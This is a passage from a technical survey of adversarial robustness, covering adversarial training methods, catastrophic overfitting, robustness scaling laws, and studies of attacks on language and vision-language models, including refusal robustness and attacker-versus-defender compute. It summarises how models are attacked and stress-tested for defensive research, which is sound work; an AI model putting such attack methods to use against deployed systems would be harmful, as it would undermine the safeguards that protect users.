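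According to the AWP paper, training with penalties on slope, curvature and departures from linearity is fast but achieves robustness only comparable to that of adversarial training. This result is modest for a practitioner but more interesting for the question about cause. When a method reproduces one effect of adversarial training and achieves similar robustness, it suggests that this effect explains much of the robustness adversarial training produces.

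### Maximizing the margin

MART, the variant of adversarial training that appears in the AWP results, widens the margin between the right class and its strongest rival. On an attacked picture, the first part of its loss is

$$-\log p_y-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k\Big)$$

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Suppose p_y is 0.5. If one wrong class has a probability of 0.4, this loss is 1.20. If the strongest wrong class has only 0.1, it is 0.80. Cross-entropy is 0.69 in both cases, because it ignores how the remaining probability is divided. MART also includes a penalty like that of TRADES, with more weight on pictures to which the network gives the correct class a low probability.

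The ranking of MART depends on the attack:

| Training method | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.10% | 52.60% |
| TRADES | 56.33% | 53.08% |
| MART | 58.56% | 51.10% |

MART is the best of the three under PGD and the worst under AutoAttack. A developer who tuned the loss function using PGD alone would have seen a gain of 2.5 points, while under AutoAttack the same change is a drop of 1.5 points. These figures cannot show whether the margin term is responsible, because MART changes two things at once. Something similar may have happened with MMA, which directly maximizes the distance to the decision boundary. An MMA network was one of the two exceptions when Kim and colleagues checked PGD against AutoAttack.

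Among Kim and colleagues' networks, larger margins on attacked training pictures also went with larger gaps between training and test robustness. This is a correlation, but it fits what Rice and colleagues saw within single training runs, where the adversarial loss on training pictures kept falling after test robustness had peaked. Kim and colleagues also cite work in which TRADES and plain adversarial training produced similar robustness with very different margins. A developer who trains for larger margins therefore needs a stopping rule or some other limit, set using robust accuracy on pictures outside the training set.

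### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Multi-step adversarial training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Fast adversarial training saves most of that computation by using the one-step attack FGSM (fast gradient sign method) to make the training examples. It sometimes fails suddenly, and accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on the training pictures. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

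The metrics available inside the training loop do not reveal a collapse in robustness. In a run described in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network continued to resist FGSM. In a repeat of the experiment that saved the network every 100 batches, clean accuracy rose as accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

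Testing on new pictures doesn't reveal that a network has overfitted to an attack if the test uses the same attack as training. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a ResNet-18's accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped on both the training and the test pictures at around epoch 13, while its test accuracy under PGD dropped. The network had overfitted to the attack, rather than to the training pictures as in robust overfitting, so its accuracy under FGSM no longer measured robustness.

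Suppose, for example, that as an attacker changes a picture, the loss rises from 0.2 to 5 halfway to the edge of the budget and then falls to 0.1 at the edge. FGSM takes one full-size step and lands at the edge, where the loss is low. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop near the peak. A network trained only against FGSM can lower its training loss by learning a loss surface with this shape, which is a form of gradient masking, as *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains.

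*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses this distortion as a warning sign. It calls a training example abnormal if the attack lowers its loss instead of raising it. A few such examples appear before the collapse, and penalizing how they vary prevented it in the paper's experiments with little extra computation. Other remedies make the single step harder to exploit. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes GradAlign, which trains the network to have similar loss gradients at the clean and attacked pictures, and N-FGSM, which uses stronger perturbations and doesn't project them back to the budget.

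The simplest safeguard is to test with an attack that training does not use. *Fast is better than free* measures PGD accuracy on a small batch of training pictures and stops training when that accuracy collapses. This saves some runs that would otherwise fail. The check takes little computation because a drop from 45% to nearly zero is obvious even on 100 pictures.

The weights that training starts from also matter. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, had almost no robustness to PGD. Fine-tuning a small part of a pretrained vision transformer with FGSM on the same data was stable at the same perturbation budget and failed only at much larger ones.

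### A recent method based on gradient concentration

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links catastrophic overfitting to two numbers that measure how concentrated the input gradient is. One of them, the participation ratio, is a soft count of the pixels that carry most of the gradient. Both numbers changed sharply when the overfitting began. The paper's method replaces the FGSM step, which changes every pixel by the same amount, with a step based on another ℓp norm.

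On CIFAR-10, the new method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 1.42 times as long to train as FGSM. Two other single-step methods, NuAT and LIET, reached 50.10% and 49.99% in the benchmark used for comparison. Under 50-step PGD, the new method had the highest accuracy of all the methods in that benchmark, at 56.12%, so the choice of attack again changed the ranking.

In a control experiment that used the same recipe with the ordinary FGSM step, one of three runs collapsed. The other two averaged 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.28 points below the new method, and their clean accuracy was about three points lower. The new step mainly made training more reliable and the network more accurate on clean pictures. It added very little robustness to runs that would have succeeded anyway, and with only three runs, the size of the improvement in reliability is uncertain.

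### Would lowering effective dimensionality make a network robust?

Khachaturov and Mullins leave open whether the lower effective dimensionality (N_eff) of adversarially trained networks causes their robustness. No one appears to have published a method that uses N_eff as a training penalty.

AWP is the closest thing to a test of whether lowering N_eff improves robustness, since it deliberately flattens the loss, lowers N_eff and raises robust accuracy. But it acts on the steepest direction, and flattening that direction hardly changes N_eff. With z = 1, halving an eigenvalue of 100 lowers its contribution only from 0.990 to 0.980. The drop in N_eff must therefore come mostly from less curved directions, and AWP may improve robustness in some other way. In the experiment with random weight changes, a flatter loss came with lower robustness, which is another reason for caution.

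The choice of loss used to measure curvature also matters. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) computed the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues of the adversarial loss for CIFAR-10 networks and found that they rose with the perturbation budget used in training. Stronger training attacks therefore made the adversarial loss more curved in its most curved directions, while Khachaturov and Mullins found that adversarial training lowered N_eff. Both results can be right because they concern different quantities, but penalizing one quantity might have the opposite effect from penalizing the other.

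A direct test would compare four kinds of network, identical in design and data:

| Network | Adversarial examples in training | N_eff |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Left alone |
| B | No | Pushed 20% to 30% below A |
| C | Yes | Left alone |
| D | Yes | Held at A's level |

If a low N_eff causes robustness, B should be more robust than A, and D less robust than C. If a low N_eff is only correlated with robustness, B should be about as fragile as A, and D about as robust as C. The line that Khachaturov and Mullins fitted also predicts the size of the causal effect.

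The penalty would be hard to build. The slope of one term of N_eff is

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+z}=\frac{z}{(\lambda+z)^2}$$

With z = 1, the derivative of N_eff with respect to an eigenvalue is 0.98 when the eigenvalue is 0.01 but only 0.0001 when it is 100. A penalty on N_eff would therefore act mainly on weakly curved directions, which the usual Lanczos estimate leaves out. Training could also lower N_eff by rescaling layers or raising confidence, neither of which makes a network more robust. Experimenters would have to fix the scale of each layer, compare networks with similar clean accuracy and confidence, and repeat each kind of training several times. They should then run AutoAttack on all the networks and check for gradient masking, since a network may satisfy the new penalty without becoming robust, as happened with FGSM training.

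## Forecasting robustness across sizes and architectures

Before training, a developer can forecast robustness only from model size, the amount of training data and the planned compute. The universal law of robustness gives only a limit on smoothness, so researchers fit curves, called scaling laws, to the results of many training runs.

### Robust accuracy and training compute

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 WideResNets of four sizes, from 36 million to 266 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They also varied the loss, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training, and gave some networks a million extra pictures made by an image generator. They measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications.

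They sorted the runs into 19 equal ranges of compute, kept the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a power law to these best runs:

$$\text{accuracy} = C\cdot \text{FLOPs}^{\alpha},\qquad C = 50.86,\quad \alpha = 0.01$$

The fit had an R² of 0.76. With an exponent this small, doubling the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.007, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to 60.4%. Ten times the compute would raise the same 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

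To see what the law implies for a larger improvement, take a developer who wants to go from 70% to 80%. C cancels out, and compute has to grow by a factor of (80/70)^(1/α). Debenedetti and colleagues give α to two decimal places, so rounding alone allows any value from about 0.005 to 0.015:

| α | Compute needed to go from 70% to 80% |
|---|---|
| 0.015 | about 7,000 times as much |
| 0.010 | about 600,000 times as much |
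| 0.005 | about 4 × 10¹¹ times as much |

Each of these factors is impractically large, so the paper's main claim, that compute alone will not solve the problem, does not depend on the exact exponent. But the forecast is too sensitive to α to use for planning a budget, since changing α by 0.01 changes it by a factor of more than 50 million.

The best of the 320 networks reached only 60.14%, so both 70% and 80% lie outside the range that Debenedetti and colleagues measured. A power law also has no upper limit, so with enough compute this one would predict accuracies above 100%. The experiment included only one run per setting, so it doesn't show how much luck contributed to the best run in each range.

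Small differences in training procedure can matter more than compute. Debenedetti and colleagues followed a published recipe that had reached 63.58%, but got 59.92%. They checked their code, architecture and settings and could not find the reason. By their own power law, closing the gap would take about 375 times as much compute.

### Robust accuracy from the training recipe

In the same paper, Debenedetti and colleagues also predict robustness from how a network is built and trained. The inputs are the parameter count, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, whether training used generated images, and whether it averaged the weights over time. They fitted gradient boosting, which sums many small decision trees, to 70% of the runs. Its predictions for the other 30% were close to the measured accuracies.

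The use of generated images, the choice of loss and the parameter count contributed most to the predictions. Without generated images, accuracy varied a lot with the loss and with weight averaging. With them, those choices mattered less and parameter count mattered more. This fits the earlier finding that parameter count is a poor guide to robustness among networks trained in very different ways.

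A predictor like this could save a developer many training runs, but only for networks similar to those already trained. As in Kim and colleagues' five-fold test, many held-out runs may have been nearly identical to runs used for fitting. A decision tree also cannot extrapolate a trend beyond its data, so it would predict the same accuracy for a network with a billion parameters as for one with 266 million and the same recipe.

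### A formula for size, data and data quality

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted a more detailed law. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures, and showed each network almost every picture only once. The pictures came from seven generators of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is zero for a perfect match.

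Written slightly more compactly than in the paper, the formula is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test pictures, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The fitted constants are:

| A | B | E | α | β | ζ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.69 | 9.89 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.28 | 0.16 |

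The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and doubling N cuts it by about 15%. The second is the loss that more data would remove. The third remains no matter how large the network and dataset become. Lower-quality images raise the third term and lower the second, because there is less to gain from adding more of them.

A straight line with an R² of 0.98 converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

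$$\text{robust accuracy} = 125.75\% - 74.96\%\cdot L$$

The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues went on to train had 366 million parameters and saw 500 million training pictures. For these values and their best generator's FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which converts to 73.6%, or roughly 72.6% under AutoAttack. The network actually reached 73.71% under AutoAttack.

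An error of about one point is good for a network that used nearly six times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the formula. Part of the error may come from the training data, since one in eight images was a real CIFAR-10 image, and real images are better than the FID of 1.65 implies.

The formula also passed a more useful test. An adversarial training run takes about 7,822·N·D FLOPs, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger network and more pictures. Minimizing L under this limit gives

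$$N \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.49},\qquad D \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.51}$$

so size and data should grow at about the same rate. By this standard the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its budget. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same compute on a network with 79 million parameters and more data, and it reached 71.59%. Parameter count would have ranked these two networks in the wrong order.

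### The predicted ceiling

If N and D grow without limit, only the third term of the formula remains. With perfect generated images, that term is 0.48, which gives a robust accuracy of 89.8%, the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. With an FID of 1.65, the term is 0.561 and the ceiling is 83.7%.

The exact ceiling is uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula that treats data quality differently, and it puts the irreducible loss at 0.52, for a ceiling of 86.8%. The line that converts loss to accuracy adds to the uncertainty. It was fitted to networks with accuracies well below 80%, and it cannot hold at every loss, because it would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero.

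With the ceiling in the formula, the cost of going from 70% to 80% depends mainly on the quality of the data. If the developer divides compute between size and data in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to FLOPs^(−0.117). The forecasts then compare as follows:

| Forecast | Compute needed to go from 70% to 80% |
|---|---|
| Power law with α = 0.01 | about 600,000 times as much |
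| Loss formula, FID of 1.65 | about 70,000 times as much |
| Loss formula, FID of 0 | about 400 times as much |

At an FID of 1.65, 80% is close to the ceiling, so gaining the last few points takes an extreme amount of compute. A better image generator raises the ceiling, and could save far more compute than any change in the size of the network. Even with perfect images, though, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics cards of 2024.

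### Attacked pictures that fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the ceiling came from a flaw in their formula or from the attacks. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of their team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these pictures, and the three people then classified the clean versions.

On average, the people named the right class for about 64% of the attacked pictures. Assuming they would also have been right about the 7,371 pictures that did not fool the network, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The resulting error rate of roughly 10% is close to the formula's limit with perfect data.

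But some of these errors are on pictures that kept their original meaning. Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had drawn something that looked like a different animal or vehicle. The rest showed nothing recognizable. People also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions, so about three points of the 10% error are unrelated to the attack.

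On some CIFAR-10 pictures, a perturbation of 8/255 can change the right answer, which affects every robustness figure at this budget. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed these invalid pictures, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The match between the two limits, 89.8% and 90.46%, is suggestive but could partly be a coincidence. The second formula gives a limit three points lower. The raters were three colleagues who knew the dataset, and they saw only pictures altered to fool one network. An attack on another network would spoil a somewhat different set of pictures. The study does establish that the target for this benchmark is below 100%, probably by 5 to 10 points.

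### What later results show

The loss formula and the power law can both be checked against networks trained since. By the estimate of 7,822·N·D, training Debenedetti and colleagues' 266-million-parameter network for 400 passes over the data took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the network reached 59.92% accuracy. The record network of 2024 took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 34 times as much. The power law predicts 62% accuracy with that much compute, or 63% if α is 0.015, but the network reached 73.71%.

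The power law's prediction was off by more than ten points because the newer network differed in training data as well as compute. It trained on 300 million distinct generated images, compared with at most one million in the earlier experiment. An exponent fitted to runs with little data describes how slowly accuracy rises when data is scarce. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that runs with generated images scaled better.

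Progress has since stopped. As of April 2026, the same network is still first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The second entry adds an extra operation to that network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

Two years without a new record are consistent with further gains requiring a lot of compute, but they don't confirm a plateau at 90% or any other level. For ten times the compute of the 2024 network, the loss formula predicts a gain of about 2.4 points and the power law about 1.7. None of the top three entries is a run of that size, so nobody has tested either prediction. The record may have stood because laboratories lost interest in using that much compute on small images.

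The constants also apply to only one dataset. The top model on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100 is still a WideResNet-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, with 42.67%. That paper's WideResNet-70-16 for CIFAR-10 scored 70.69%, so applying the CIFAR-10 formula to CIFAR-100 would give an error of nearly 30 points.

### A trend across 36 image models

All of these laws describe WideResNets. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a trend across designs. They tested 36 image models, including ResNets, vision transformers and models trained on pairs of pictures and captions, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Their measure was the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. The fitted line is

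$$\text{attack success (\%)} = -13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + 141.18$$

so a model ten times as large has a success rate 13.39 points lower. Larger models usually had more training data too. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, ten times the parameters still lowered the success rate by 12.53 points, while ten times the data lowered it by only 0.46.

The line cannot hold for much larger models. It reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and is negative beyond that, which is impossible for a success rate. An S-shaped curve would avoid negative values, but the data stop at 2.9 billion parameters, where the line gives 14%, so they don't show how the curve would flatten.

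Individual models also lie far from the line. SwinV2-L, a vision transformer with 198 million parameters, had a success rate of 16.8%, while the line predicts 30%. The best model, DINOv2-G, had 10.3% against a predicted 20%. The error for SwinV2-L is as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in size. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the line to all 36 models, so they did not test how well it predicts a new model.

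A bigger difficulty is that the success rate is weak evidence of worst-case robustness, because it averages over six kinds of change, none of them optimised to fool a particular model. The changes are random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of overlaid geometric pattern, pasted objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic versions of the same objects. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

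This may be why their result differs so much from that of Khachaturov and Mullins, who found little correlation between size and robustness across families. Larger models are usually better at recognizing unusual pictures, and the six changes mostly test that ability. The range of sizes was also much wider.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) provides an informal check of the line on two larger models. It tested Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, which take both pictures and text, on 200 pictures altered by attacks on other networks. For models with 72 billion and 90 billion parameters, the line predicts success rates of −4% and −5.5%. The altered pictures cut accuracy from 57.0% to 13.0% for the first model and from 63.5% to 27.0% for the second. Because the line is based on different changes and a different task, these results do not refute it for its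 own six categories, but they do show that such a line does not predict how well a large model withstands an adversary.

### Language models and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. These models predate 2025 and are small by current standards. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as recognizing spam or judging whether a film review is positive, because success is easy to define for these.

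Without any safety training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, an attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model, but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Qwen2.5 showed some benefit from size on two of its four classification tasks.

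These results agree with those of Tamber and colleagues, whose 3-billion-parameter reward model resisted editing attacks better than their 8-billion-parameter one. Parameter count therefore doesn't reliably predict the robustness of language models without adversarial training, even within a family. The exception in the study was a test of whether chat models refuse harmful requests, where larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training these models had already received.

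Adversarial training gave much steadier trends. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of clean and attacked text. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more compute, and their total compute was higher than that of small models.

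A developer would therefore prefer a large model when adversarial examples are scarce and a small one when compute is. However, where large models started out more robust, adversarial training left their proportional lead about the same.

Larger models were also more robust when the test attack differed somewhat from the training attack, but no model of any size was reliably robust when the two differed more. A forecast based on one attack therefore applies only to similar attacks.

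### Attack compute against defence compute

A forecast needs more than the success rate under a fixed attack, because an attacker can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate rises smoothly with the attacker's compute, both before and after adversarial training. They then asked how much compute the attacker needs to keep the success rate at 2% as the defender trains for longer.

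On a plot with logarithmic axes, the answer is roughly a straight line for each model size. If its slope is s, then

$$\text{attack compute needed} \propto (\text{defence compute})^{s}$$

A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to increase compute by the same factor as the defender. The slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia in the spam test. If the slope were 0.5, for example, and the defender used 100 times as much compute, the attacker would need only 10 times as much. At a fixed model size, attackers therefore gain when both sides double their compute.

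Moving to a larger model shifts the whole line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates the trend well past 12 billion parameters, and the slope is worse for the defender when the attack is new. However, the slopes alone overstate the defender's disadvantage, because a developer does adversarial training once, while an attacker has to use compute on each input.

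### Compute spent when the model answers

Developers can also use more compute after training, for example by letting a model reason longer before it answers. According to McDonald and colleagues, Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that longer reasoning made OpenAI's models more robust to many text attacks. The benefit was much smaller for altered images, where the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the longest reasoning tested.

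McDonald and colleagues propose an explanation: extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles something in the training data. A model that cannot make sense of an altered picture has little to reason about. If so, reasoning should help most in models that are already robust. They tested this on three versions of one vision-language model, LLaVA, with different amounts of adversarial training. These are the accuracies on the 200 altered pictures:

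| Adversarial training | Direct answer | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 6.5 points |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 points |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 points |

The gains rise in the predicted order, and McDonald and colleagues count only the last two as statistically significant. But the first two gains differ by only six pictures out of 200, which could easily be chance. The results on clean pictures provide a stronger argument. The first model gained the most there, 12.5 points, so it could benefit from reasoning in general, and it lost about half of that benefit under attack.

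In another experiment, they lengthened the prompt by repeating an instruction to resist the attacker, and counted how many steps an attack on the picture needed to succeed. Repeating the instruction five times raised the average from 6.2 to 7.4 steps for the model without adversarial training and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most robust model. The attack's perturbation budget was 64/255, eight times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. In one case, the attack on the robust model succeeded only by making a ball look like a cube. This is partly the kind of success that Bartoldson and colleagues call invalid, because a person might also answer "cube".

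With a smaller budget of 16/255, the model with light adversarial training benefited too. A larger reasoning model, with about 20 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. It gained significantly from thousands of extra words of reasoning only after its image-processing part received light adversarial training.

These findings are not yet a scaling law, because they give a direction but no formula. The direction may also reverse in some settings. McDonald and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, also from 2025, which found that more reasoning can increase the risk when an attacker can see the reasoning or when the model acts on its own.

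### Within one family and across architectures

The forecasts differ in which models researchers fitted them to and in how they tested them afterwards:

| Forecast | Fitted to | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from compute (Debenedetti and colleagues) | WideResNets | More than ten points too low for a later WideResNet |
| Accuracy from the recipe (Debenedetti and colleagues) | WideResNets | Close for held-out runs of the same experiment |
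| Loss from size, data and quality (Bartoldson and colleagues) | WideResNets | About one point too low for a larger WideResNet |
| Attack success from size (Zimmerli and colleagues) | 36 models of many designs | No held-out test, and no worst-case attacks |
| Fewer training rounds for larger models (Howe and colleagues) | Pythia and Qwen2.5 | A trend without a common formula |

Only the loss formula has predicted a larger network's robust accuracy under a strong attack. That network belonged to the same family as the smaller ones and was trained on the same kind of data with nearly the same method. No law for robustness to worst-case attacks has passed such a test on a new architecture. Bartoldson and colleagues list vision transformers on ImageNet as future work.

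The formula has no term for architecture, so it predicts the same robustness for any two designs with the same N, D and FID. Design does affect robustness, though the effect was small in the one comparison reported, where a modified WideResNet raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07%. Until someone fits a law with such a term, a developer who switches to a new design has to train several small versions of it and fit the constants again. Those runs also show whether the new design follows the same kind of curve.
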